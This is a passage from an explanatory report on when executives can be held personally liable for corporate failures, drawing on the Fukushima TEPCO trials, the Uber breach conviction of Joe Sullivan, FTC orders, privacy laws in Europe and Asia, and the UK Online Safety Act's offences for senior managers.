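Japanese courts spent more than a decade on a case with that difficulty. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had built four of the reactors at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on ground 10 metres above sea level. In 2002 a government earthquake research body concluded that an earthquake causing a major tsunami could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including off Fukushima. It estimated the chance of such an earthquake somewhere along that stretch at about 20% over 30 years.

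The judgment in the shareholders' case, published by Courts of Japan, describes how a higher tsunami estimate reached TEPCO's leaders. On 16 February 2008 the president and other executives attended a meeting on earthquake safety. According to one slide, the company's tsunami estimate for the plant would rise from 5.5 metres to at least 7.7, and perhaps further. The minutes record no discussion of the slide and no instructions. The executives later denied that anyone had explained it to them. The judges rejected that denial, but found that the executives had received only a brief early notice.

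By the spring, a TEPCO subsidiary had applied the government body's assessment to the plant and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. On 10 June engineers spent over an hour and a half explaining the result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, and told him that keeping the water out would require a wall about 10 metres high on top of the site. In July he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers examine the assessment before TEPCO committed to building anything. He told his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, about this in August. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the site and cut off the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

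Muto was in a similar position to the vice-president in the example case, with the important difference that Muto asked for a second opinion. Roughly, the courts had to decide how much that difference should matter.

Prosecutors declined to charge anyone. A citizens' panel, which in Japan can force a prosecution, voted twice to charge Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, a bulletin from an anti-nuclear group. Court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted them for professional negligence causing death and injury. The victims included 44 hospital patients who died after the evacuation disrupted their care. The maximum sentence was five years, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised*.

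The trial court acquitted all three in 2019, and an appeal court agreed in 2023. Katsumata died in 2024, which ended the case against him. The Supreme Court of Japan (2025) upheld the other two acquittals on 5 March 2025, so they are final.

The courts' reasoning depended on what could have prevented the accident. The prosecution did not argue that TEPCO could have finished a sea wall in time, so the only measure left was to shut the plant down. The courts considered that a drastic step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity. They therefore required strong grounds for expecting such a tsunami, and held that the 2002 assessment did not provide them. The body that produced the assessment had rated its reliability as fairly low, and other public authorities had not fully adopted it. The courts concluded that the prosecution had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that the men could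 foresee the tsunami in the sense the offence required. Masahide Maeda's *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025), a commentary by a criminal law scholar, describes the result as the one to expect from earlier Japanese case law on negligence.

Koichi Kusano, one of the Supreme Court judges, agreed with the acquittals but thought the prosecution could have made a different case. In his view, TEPCO had a duty to report the 15.7-metre figure promptly to the government. It waited more than two years and ten months, until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The government could order a plant to meet its technical standards, and every reactor had to stop for inspection at least once every 13 months. Kusano reasoned that if the executives had reported the figure in 2008, the government might have ordered protective measures. The reactors might then have been unable to restart after their next inspection until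 those measures were finished, and all of them might have been shut down when the tsunami came.

He conceded that it would take careful study to say whether the government would have given that order. But under his approach, a prosecutor would have to prove much less about what an executive foresaw. An executive may reasonably doubt that a danger is real enough to justify closing a power station and still have no good reason to keep it from the regulator.

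American nuclear law already imposes a personal duty of this kind. Since 1974, directors and responsible officers of companies that build, run or supply nuclear plants have had to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, unless they know the agency has already been adequately informed. The law names vice-presidents with authority over the work as "responsible officers". Anyone who "knowingly and consciously" fails to give notice faces a civil penalty that can now exceed $300,000 a day. The vice-president in the example case might be liable under this rule even if the danger had never hurt anyone, but the chief executive, who saw only the summary, would not be.

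TEPCO's shareholders were more successful at first when they sued five former executives for the company's losses. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion at the time, as Fortune (2022) reported. The court found the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable and condemned the "extreme irrationality" of Muto's delay, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). It also found it highly probable that prompt instructions from the four would have prevented the accident. It did not hold the fifth, Akio Komori, liable because he became responsible too late to make a difference.

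The Tokyo High Court cancelled the whole award on 6 June 2025. This civil case did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the shareholders still had to prove that the executives could have foreseen the tsunami. The court thought that construction could not realistically have finished in time, so it too asked whether the evidence was strong enough to require a shutdown. It gave weight to the fact that the engineers, outside academics and regulators had not seen such a tsunami as a pressing risk either. TEPCO's engineers had wanted to use the 2002 assessment mainly because they expected an expert on the regulator's review panel to insist on it.

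The court found that none of the other executives had more information than Muto, or a duty to have more, so they could not be liable if he was not. It also held that although Japanese law makes a nuclear operator compensate victims without proof of fault, the ordinary rules on fault still apply to its directors.

The Tokyo High Court added that, since the accident, nuclear company directors should face a stricter standard, under which less specific signs of danger would be enough. This did not help the shareholders, who planned to appeal to the Supreme Court, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

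### Does fear of prosecution stop people reporting?

The main objection to prosecuting people over accidents is that it makes others keep quiet about their mistakes, so the next accident comes without warning. The best-known evidence comes from air traffic control. In 2001 Denmark passed a law giving controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported incidents promptly. Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three controllers after an airliner abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam in 1998 because another aircraft was crossing the runway. Controllers said that incident reports then fell by about half.

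These figures make it plausible that fear suppresses reports, but the Danish law also made it an offence not to report, so protection can't explain the whole increase. A rise in reports also doesn't show that accidents fell. More importantly for executives, both examples concern front-line staff reporting their own errors, and a law that punished only chief executives would leave a controller as protected from punishment as before.

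The objection can still apply higher up. If liability depends on what an executive knew, each written warning could become evidence against them, so they may discourage warnings. Engineers may also soften what they write to protect a manager they like. The handout for Muto's briefing in June 2008 listed a "risk" in showing outside experts the current results. It didn't specify the risk, but companies evidently have reasons to be careful with bad news long before any prosecution.

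Supporters of personal liability reply that the law can protect reports and still punish recklessness and concealment. The Danish law does roughly this, as does the American duty to notify the nuclear regulator, because passing on information is the safest course for the person who has it. Due diligence duties also help, because an officer who discourages bad news is failing to maintain a process for receiving it.

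The line between error and recklessness is hard to draw, and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker has long argued that the important question is who gets to draw it.

A prosecutor or judge assesses recklessness after the accident, when the danger looks obvious. Concealment is easier to judge in hindsight, because the court mostly has to establish who had the information, when they had it and whether they passed it on.

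### The industries compared

The table compares these rules with the food and drug doctrine and the British regime for senior bankers. The penalties shown are the maximums for an individual.

| Industry and rule | Who is named in advance | What they must do | Fault required | Who bears the burden | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | Accountable manager | Fund and run operations within the rules | Depends on national law | Usually the prosecution | Depends on national law |
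| Workplace safety, Australia | Nobody; the duty covers all officers | Exercise due diligence | Lack of reasonable steps for a fine; recklessness or, in places, gross negligence for prison | Prosecution | 5 years in the original model law; more in some places |
| Industrial manslaughter, Australia | Nobody | Avoid causing a worker's death | Serious negligence or recklessness, depending on the place | Prosecution | 20 years to life |
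| Coal mining, Queensland | Site senior executive and other post-holders | Keep risk acceptable and run the safety system | None for a basic breach, but a defence of proper precautions | Prosecution for the breach; accused for the defence | Prison for the most serious breaches; 20 years for industrial manslaughter by a senior officer |
| Nuclear power, Japan (criminal negligence) | Nobody | Guard against foreseeable danger | Negligence | Prosecution | 5 years |
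| Nuclear power, US (reporting defects) | Nobody; the duty covers directors and responsible officers | Notify the regulator | Knowing and conscious failure | Regulator | Civil penalty |
| Food and drugs, US | Nobody | Prevent and correct violations | None, or negligence; courts disagree | Prosecution | 1 year for a first offence without intent to defraud or mislead |
| Banking, UK | Senior managers approved by the regulator | Take reasonable steps in their own area | Lack of reasonable steps | Regulator | Unlimited fine and a ban |

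Several of these mechanisms would be hard to copy in a younger industry. An accountable manager's signature matters because the company needs an approval to operate and the regulator has approved the manual that the signature refers to. Without an operating approval or an approved manual, the signature would be little more than a promise to be careful. Queensland's site senior executives can defend themselves by pointing to a recognised standard, but only if one exists. Kusano's argument depends on a regulator that can understand a tsunami calculation, a technical standard to enforce, and inspections that stop the reactor.

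Inspectors also rely on companies to report their own data honestly. In September 2026 two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned in a scandal over tampering with earthquake data, according to Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026).

Other mechanisms have fewer requirements. Due diligence duties and industrial manslaughter laws already apply to businesses with no licence, and a confidential reporting channel mainly needs a recipient whom people trust. But courts still need some idea of what a reasonable precaution is, and where an industry has no agreed standards, each side will bring its own experts on this.

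Agreed standards can protect executives as well as expose them to liability. TEPCO had followed the civil engineers' method for estimating tsunamis, which did not place a source of large tsunamis in the trench off Fukushima. Seventeen of the 29 members of the committee behind that method worked for power companies, related firms or the contractors that did the research. The High Court found no evidence of bias and treated the method as the only established one, which counted in the executives' favour.

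## What can happen to executives over privacy violations and data breaches?

Most privacy laws place duties on the company that holds the data. Unlike workplace safety laws, they seldom require officers to exercise due diligence. Executives therefore rarely face punishment when their company loses customers' data through carelessness, but they can go to prison for misleading a regulator about the loss.

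### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

Joe Sullivan became chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015. He appears to be the first executive American prosecutors charged over his response to a data breach by outside criminals, according to Sidley's *White Collar* (2022).

In 2014 a hacker found a login key for Uber's cloud storage in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, and downloaded data on tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began investigating Uber's security before Sullivan joined the company. Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had worked in a computer-hacking unit, helped Uber respond to the investigation. On 4 November 2016 he testified to the FTC about how Uber stored its keys and data.

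Ten days later, Sullivan received an email from someone who had broken in again. Hackers had entered Uber's private GitHub account, found the same kind of key and downloaded unencrypted data, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers. The breach exposed information on some 57 million people. According to rulings reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the jury heard that over the next few weeks Sullivan told a subordinate, "This can't get out", and commented in the response team's log that the breach could "play very badly based on previous assertions". A witness understood "previous assertions" to mean what Uber had told the FTC.

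Uber had a "bug bounty" programme, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. Craig Clark, an Uber lawyer who reported to Sullivan, told the jury that Sullivan had asked how to fit the breach into it. Clark testified under immunity, according to Courthouse News. The programme's usual maximum payment was $10,000, but Uber paid these hackers $100,000. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements stating that they had not taken or stored any data. Clark testified that this wording was Sullivan's idea, and that Sullivan said it would stay when Clark pointed out that it was incorrect. The hackers first signed under pseudonyms, then signed again in their real names after Uber identified them.

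Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan later approved new statements to the agency that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. In autumn 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about the breach, but left out its scale and the size of the payment, and falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Much like the chief executive in the example case, Khosrowshahi had received a summary that omitted the important part. When he found out the rest, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

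Sullivan was tried for concealing the breach, not for the quality of Uber's security. He faced one count of obstructing the FTC's proceeding, which carries up to five years in prison, and one of misprision of a felony, which carries up to three. A person commits misprision by knowing of someone else's felony, not reporting it and taking active steps to conceal it. The felony here was the hackers' break-in. Prosecutors would have had no basis for either charge if Sullivan had promptly reported the breach to the FTC. They had added three counts of wire fraud in 2021 but dropped them before trial. The jury convicted him on both remaining counts in October 2022.

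Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 Judge William Orrick sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. He warned that a defendant in a similar case tomorrow would go to prison even with "the character of Pope Francis" (Axios, *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach*, 2023).

According to Sullivan's lawyers, Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Judge Orrick said at sentencing that the payment and the agreements were "part of the ability to solve the problem" rather than a cover-up, because they had kept the data from spreading. But four months earlier he had ruled that a rational juror could infer that the payment was meant to keep the breach from the public and so from the FTC. The two views are compatible, since a payment can protect customers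 and also hide the breach from a regulator.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025). Three of Sullivan's arguments bear on what an executive can be guilty of:

- He argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The court did not decide whether that mattered, because Uber admittedly had such a duty. In the judges' view, a jury that found he had withheld the information to impede the investigation must also have found that he wilfully caused Uber to break its duty.
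- He argued that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the event, so there was no felony to conceal. Judge Margaret McKeown answered that authorisation depends on the moment of access, and that the crime "could not be laundered through an NDA".
- He argued that the judge should have told jurors to look for a "nexus", meaning that his conduct was likely to obstruct the FTC's proceeding and that he knew it. The court held that the standard instructions already implied a nexus. His lawyers say that two other federal appeals courts require jurors to be told of it.

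The Ninth Circuit amended its opinion in November 2025 without changing the result. The appeal ended on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court declined to take the case (*Order List*, 2026).

### Who else at Uber knew

Sullivan's lawyers say that 31 other employees knew of the incident as it unfolded, including Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, and two in-house lawyers, one of whom managed the FTC case. Prosecutors say in the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* that Sullivan withheld the breach from every lawyer working on that case. The two sides still disagree about whether any lawyer on the FTC case knew of the breach, even after a trial with 15 volumes of transcript.

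The evidence is clearer that Uber's general counsel, its most senior lawyer, did not know about the breach. The Ninth Circuit noted that Sullivan had not told her, though he told other employees he had. *Ex-Uber GC 'Shocked' She Wasn't Told Of Hack, Jury Hears* (Eslinger, 2022) reports her testimony that she was "shocked" and that Kalanick had never told her either. Sullivan said he had called Kalanick about the breach immediately. But halfway through the trial, the evidence had left it largely unclear who made the final decision to pay, according to Courthouse News' *Former Uber general counsel testifies ex-security chief downplayed 2016 data breach*.

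Quartz reported that at sentencing Orrick called Kalanick "at least as culpable" as Sullivan and expressed surprise that prosecutors had not charged him. But to convict Kalanick of obstruction, prosecutors would have had to prove that he meant to impede the FTC, not just that he knew about the breach and approved the payment. Against Sullivan, they could point to his testimony from ten days before the email, his edits to the agreements and his comment in the log.

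Security executives worried that Sullivan's case would make them scapegoats for attacks they could not stop. Marshall Miller, a senior Justice Department official, tried to reassure compliance staff by calling Sullivan's actions an "acute outlier" (Nicodemus, 2022). The next prominent case against a security chief also concerned what he had said about security. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, for allegedly misleading investors. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the agency dropped the rest in November 2025.

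### When the FTC names an individual

The FTC can act against an executive without proving a crime. Courts will issue an order governing an individual's future conduct if that person took part in the company's unlawful practice or had authority to control it. The FTC must prove what the person knew only when it wants them to pay money back. It must then show that they knew of the deception, were recklessly indifferent to it or deliberately avoided learning of it.

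The test for an order is about as broad as the *Park* doctrine, but the consequences are milder. In most privacy cases the FTC uses the broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and it generally cannot fine anyone for a first violation of that ban. A person who later violates an order risks civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

The FTC often names individuals in fraud cases but rarely in privacy cases (Axios, *FTC targets Drizly CEO in proposed order following 2020 data breach*, 2022). One exception was James Cory Rellas, the CEO of Drizly, an alcohol-delivery company. In 2018 an employee posted Drizly's cloud login details on GitHub, and intruders used the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency. In 2020 a hacker got in through an executive's GitHub account, which had a reused password, and took data on about 2.5 million customers. The FTC alleged that the first incident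 had alerted Rellas to the weaknesses and that he had not fixed them. It also pointed out that he had hired senior executives for finance, law and marketing but none for security.

The order, which became final in January 2023, imposes security duties on Rellas for ten years wherever he works, but it did not fine him (Chakravarty and Zambrano, 2023, *Federal Trade Commission Finalizes Order Holding Drizly, LLC and Its CEO Accountable*). If he leads another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must ensure that it has a proper security programme. Commissioner Christine Wilson dissented from naming him, objecting that the FTC was second-guessing how chief executives divide their attention. She also objected that the order did not say what happens if the owners of his next company refuse to let him comply, a gap that JD Supra also noted.

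In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had broken a 2012 order by misleading users about who could see their data. The FTC did not name Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, as a defendant, and the settlement released the company's officers and directors from claims that they had violated the 2012 order. But a new order required Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that Facebook's privacy programme met the order's requirements, and he could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the deal, and both thought the FTC had grounds to pursue Zuckerberg. The majority replied that the settlement secured more than a court was likely to award after years of litigation.

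The difference between the two cases is more likely due to bargaining power than to the legal test. Zuckerberg controlled most of Facebook's votes, so he had at least as much authority over its practices as Rellas had over Drizly's. But Facebook could afford to fight for years over whether its founder was named, and Drizly probably could not. A more recent case that fits this pattern began in September 2025, when the FTC sued the small company behind Sendit, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, and its chief executive, Hunter Rice, alleging that the company had collected children's data unlawfully.

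### The shareholders' suit against Meta's directors

Facebook's shareholders brought a derivative suit to make its leaders repay about $8 billion in penalties and other costs, including the settlement. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue directors and officers on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. The defendants included Zuckerberg, former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and several current and former directors of the company, now called Meta.

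The suit was in Delaware, where directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. Shareholders must show that the directors made no effort to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored the information it produced. Honest carelessness is not enough, so the case depended heavily on what each person knew about Facebook's compliance with the 2012 order. The shareholders also alleged that the board had overpaid the FTC to keep Zuckerberg's name out of its complaint. The defendants denied wrongdoing.

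In January 2025 a judge found that Sandberg had probably deleted relevant emails from a personal account. As a sanction, he required her to prove her defences by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. A court can therefore raise an executive's burden of proof after evidence goes missing, but only if the other side can first show that the evidence existed.

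The trial opened on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg or Sandberg had testified. The settlement, disclosed that November, was $190 million, roughly 2% of what the shareholders had sought. Insurers commonly pay settlements of this kind. Because the case settled, no court ruled on what the directors had known.

### Certification and the Wyden bill

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed applying something like Zuckerberg's certification duty to all large companies that hold personal data. His Mind Your Own Business Act, introduced in 2019 and again in 2021, would make them report to the FTC each year on whether they had complied with the Act's privacy and security rules. It would cover companies with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue and data on more than a million people, and any company with data on more than 50 million.

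The chief executive would have to certify the report. One who knowingly certified a false report could receive up to 10 years in prison and a fine of $1 million or 5% of their highest recent annual pay, whichever was greater. For an intentional false certification, the maximums would be 20 years and the greater of $5 million or 25% of that pay. Congress has not passed the bill. The prison terms match those in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

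A signature helps prosecutors because the offence is then the false statement itself, which has a date, a fixed text and an undisputed author. Otherwise, they must work out from scattered messages what an executive knew during a violation, and then connect that knowledge to the company's offence. Chief executives who have to certify something also usually ask their subordinates to certify their own parts first, which leaves a record of who vouched for what.

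The prosecution would still have to prove that the executive knew the report was false. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. Several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to a huge accounting fraud and testified that Scrushy knew of it. He said they had deceived him, and in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count.

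In the example case, a chief executive who relied on the incomplete summary when signing would not be guilty under Wyden's bill. The vice-president would be in more danger if the company had asked each division to sign, since leaving out the engineer's report would then mean signing something false. That signature would also give investigators a place to start, even if the vice-president faced no criminal penalty.

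A milder version is already in force for financial companies in New York. Since 2024, the state's financial regulator has required each company's highest-ranking executive and head of information security to sign a yearly statement. They must either certify that the company materially complied with the cybersecurity rules or admit that it did not and say where it fell short. Without the option to admit a failure, executives would have a reason not to look too closely.

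### Europe: the company is usually the one liable

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to "controllers", who decide why and how to use personal data, and to "processors", who handle it for them. Either can be an individual, but in business it is nearly always the company. A director does not become a controller merely by running a company that is one. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

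Courts have occasionally held directors personally liable for privacy violations. In one case, a managing director had hired a detective to look into a man's criminal past. An appeal court in Dresden held in 2021 that the director was a data controller alongside his company, and ordered the two to pay €5,000. He had made the decision himself, so the ruling gives claimants little help against a director who only failed to supervise.

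European regulators also have less need than prosecutors to find out who was at fault. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that regulators can fine a company without identifying an individual wrongdoer or showing that management knew of the violation, as long as they show that the company broke the law intentionally or negligently. This makes companies easier to punish, but it also means an investigation can end without establishing who knew.

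The GDPR leaves other penalties, including criminal ones, to national law. In Germany, knowingly passing on many people's non-public data without authority and for commercial gain carries up to three years in prison. In Britain, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, the Data Protection Act 2018 applies the same test of consent, connivance or neglect to directors as workplace safety law, but it covers far fewer failings. It is an offence to lie to the regulator or destroy information the regulator has requested, but not to have poor data security. The only penalty under the Act is a fine.

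The most determined attempts to hold managers personally liable concern Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition service for the police. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it a total of more than €90 million. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that the GDPR applies to it, so the fines have been very hard to collect.

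When the Dutch regulator announced its €30.5 million fine against Clearview in September 2024, it said it would investigate whether it could also fine the company's directors. It said directors are already liable under Dutch law if they know the company is violating the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and choose not to. Knowledge should be easier to prove here than in most cases, since several regulators had publicly told Clearview that its conduct was illegal. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, under a law that allows up to a year in prison. noyb reasoned that managers who can ignore a foreign fine may still want to travel to Europe. Neither effort appears to have led to a personal fine or criminal charge so far.

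### China and South Korea: personal fines and a duty for chief executives

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, makes fines on the people directly responsible a standard penalty. For a serious violation, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover. They can also fine the managers and staff responsible between 100,000 and 1 million yuan each, and ban them from senior posts for a time.

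Regulators used the top of that range in July 2022 against Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company. They fined the company 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for illegally collecting and handling personal data, and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan (about $148,000) each. The personal fines were small for people of their wealth, and the published decision gave little detail about what either had known or done. Since January 2026, amendments to a separate cybersecurity law have also allowed personal fines of up to 1 million yuan for the most serious security failures.

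South Korea has moved away from criminal punishment for poor data security. Until 2023, individuals could be prosecuted if inadequate safeguards led to a leak. That year's reforms replaced the offence with larger fines for companies. In 2025, leaks at the mobile operator SK Telecom and the online retailer Coupang exposed the data of tens of millions of people, and Coupang's Korean chief executive resigned.

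The National Assembly responded with amendments that took effect in September 2026. They raise the maximum corporate fine from 3% to 10% of turnover for the worst cases, such as repeated violations through intent or gross negligence. They also make the chief executive, who must provide the necessary staff and money, ultimately responsible for protecting personal data. This resembles the role of an airline's accountable manager, but usually no operating approval is at stake. The company still pays the fine.

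## Can the heads of online platforms be punished for failing to protect users?

Britain's online safety law goes further than South Korea's new privacy rules because it allows prison sentences of up to two years for a platform's managers. But these are mostly for deceiving or defying the regulator, not for harm to users.

The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires social media services, search engines and pornography sites to protect users from illegal content, and children from some legal content too. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. As the law firm RPC explains in *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act*, directors can be criminally liable under the Act only for specific offences, not for everything their company does.

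### Named managers and the regulator's orders

Ofcom can send a company an information notice to demand, for example, its internal research on how its recommendations affect children. Ofcom can also use the notice to require the company to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure a proper answer. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in deciding how the company complies with the Act or in managing its compliance. The company chooses the person, who need not be a director.

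The named manager commits an offence if the company breaks the rules on information notices and the manager "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent it. The manager can be guilty without having known what the company was doing. But the prosecution must prove that the manager failed to take those steps, because the failure is part of the offence rather than a defence.

The defences are narrow. Depending on the offence, managers can escape conviction if they were not in the job at the time, had been in it too briefly to act, or did not know that the company had named them. Section 110 of the Act requires the accused to "show" these things, but section 201 makes this an evidential burden only, so the legal burden stays with the prosecution.

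A separate offence protects children. When Ofcom finds that a platform has broken its duties, it can issue a confirmation decision, which may order the company to take particular steps by a deadline. Under section 138, disobeying the order without a reasonable excuse is a crime if the order concerns child sexual abuse content or certain duties to children, such as keeping them away from pornography. The order is addressed to the company, so to convict an individual, prosecutors normally have to prove consent, connivance or neglect, as in British workplace safety law. The Act does not specify who must prove a reasonable excuse. In comparable offences, English courts have usually required the prosecution to disprove an excuse once the accused has raised it.

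| What the company did | Which individuals can be guilty | What Ofcom must do first | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to comply with an information notice | The named manager, for not taking all reasonable steps; officers, for consent, connivance or neglect | Send the notice, then issue a provisional finding and a confirmation decision that the company disobeys | Fine |
| Gave false or unreadable information, or destroyed it | The same people | Send the notice | 2 years |
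| Disobeyed an order on children's safety or child sexual abuse content | Officers, for consent, connivance or neglect | Issue a confirmation decision | 2 years |
| Disobeyed an order on intimate images (since June 2026) | Officers, for consent, connivance or neglect | Issue a confirmation decision | 2 years |

The rules on named managers have two gaps. First, a manager is "named" only if the company names them in its response to Ofcom's notice, so if the company ignores the notice, there is no named manager to prosecute. Prosecutors would instead have to show an officer's consent, connivance or neglect. Second, once Ofcom has fined the company for an information offence, nobody can prosecute the named manager for failing to prevent it. Ofcom therefore has to choose between fining the company and seeing the manager prosecuted, and a fine is much easier to impose. In October 2025 it fined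 the American message board 4chan £20,000, plus daily penalties, for not answering a notice, which ruled out prosecuting any named manager over the same failure.

No executive appears to have been prosecuted under the Online Safety Act so far. The information offences have been in force since January 2024, but Ofcom could not enforce the main duties on illegal content until March 2025, or those on children until July 2025. Even so, supporters of the Act complain that enforcement is a "paper tiger", as the internet lawyer Graham Smith reports in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026).

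### Why Parliament chose to punish defiance

In January 2023, Conservative rebels in the House of Commons wanted to make managers criminally liable for breaches of the child safety duties. Donaldson (2023) reported in *Britain plans to jail tech company bosses who don't protect kids* that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was preparing to give way. The compromise kept the prison terms, but for disobeying Ofcom rather than for breaching the duties themselves. Ministers took the idea from a 2022 Irish law, under which managers risk prosecution only after their company ignores a regulator's notice to end a violation. Ministers said the compromise would not affect people who had tried in good faith to comply.

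The extra step of an order is justified because many of the Act's duties are to use "proportionate" systems, and people can reasonably disagree about what is proportionate for a dating app or a fishing forum. If breaching such a duty were itself a crime, a jury would have to decide what was proportionate with one person's liberty at stake. Smith argues that people subject to the Act should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what it requires of them. An order makes this much easier because it sets out what the company must do and by when.

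An order also makes it easier to prove what executives knew. Suppose the company in the example case runs a video app, and the engineer's report warned that its recommendations were leading children to videos about self-harm. The vice-president commits no offence under the Act by shelving the report, even if children are then harmed. If Ofcom asks for the company's research and the vice-president leaves the report out of the answer, the company may have committed an information offence. A chief executive named in that answer could be guilty too if they did nothing to check it. And if Ofcom orders the company to change its recommendations, a chief executive who has received the order can hardly claim they didn't know about the problem.

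The drawback is that managers cannot face these charges until Ofcom has investigated, which can take many months. A company that complies at the last moment has committed no crime under section 138, even if its users were harmed in the meantime.

### What Britain added in 2026, and what it only announced

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended the section 138 offence to intimate images shared without consent. Since 29 June 2026, platforms have had to run systems designed to take such an image down within 48 hours of a report from the person in it or someone acting for them. The duty covers identical and near-identical copies that the platform finds, and search engines have a similar duty. A platform can refuse if it considers that the image is not legally an intimate image or that the person reporting it has no standing to do so.

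Executives commit the offence by disobeying an Ofcom decision about the 48-hour limit, not by missing the limit itself. The government made the offence sound broader in a press release of 10 April, *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography*, in which the online safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned tech bosses that "if they fail to remove these images they could face jail". Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, described the offence more precisely six days later in the House of Lords, in a debate published as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

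The Act also lets authorised officers order platforms to remove illegal content about weapons. Platforms must appoint a content manager, and the penalties are civil, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the scheme as making senior managers personally liable if they fail to act on such content.

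One new offence targets the harm directly, and the prosecution must prove more. Parliament has made it a crime to make, possess or supply a tool designed to generate sexual images of children, with up to five years in prison. If a company commits this offence, its officers are also guilty if they consented to it or connived in it, but neglect is not enough. The offence did not come into force with the intimate-image rules in June.

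Another plan has only been announced. On 8 June 2026 the government gave Apple, Google and other companies three months to make phones and tablets detect and block nude images for children, and said it would legislate if they did not. Shabana Mahmood (2026), as Home Secretary, said the law would include fines and that ministers were exploring criminal liability for tech bosses "as a last resort".

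The deadline passed without a full agreement. On 9 September the government, by then led by Andy Burnham, said that Apple and Google had made progress but not enough, and that it would prepare legislation. The press release, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), lists three principles for the law: blocking must cover every feature of the device, it must be on by default, and only adults who have verified their age can switch it off. None of these principles concerns executives, and for now no executive can go to prison over the issue. Ministers said they would reconsider the need for the law if the companies solved the problem themselves. *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that child safety groups supported the plan, while privacy experts warned about the scanning of people's devices.

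### Spain, the European Parliament and France

In February 2026, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, proposed making executives criminally liable if their platforms failed to remove illegal or hateful content. He announced it alongside a ban on social media for under-16s. His government has no majority of its own in parliament, and the proposal on executives does not appear to have become law. The proposal's effect would depend heavily on its drafting, especially on whether executives would be liable only after ignoring an order to remove content.

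The European Parliament's proposal is closer to the British approach. In November 2025, Parliament voted 483 to 92, with 86 abstentions, for a resolution on protecting children online. The resolution suggested making senior managers personally liable for "serious and persistent" non-compliance, particularly with rules on minors and age checks. It has no legal force. Only the European Commission can formally propose such a law, and the EU's existing Digital Services Act provides for fines on companies, not prison for their managers.

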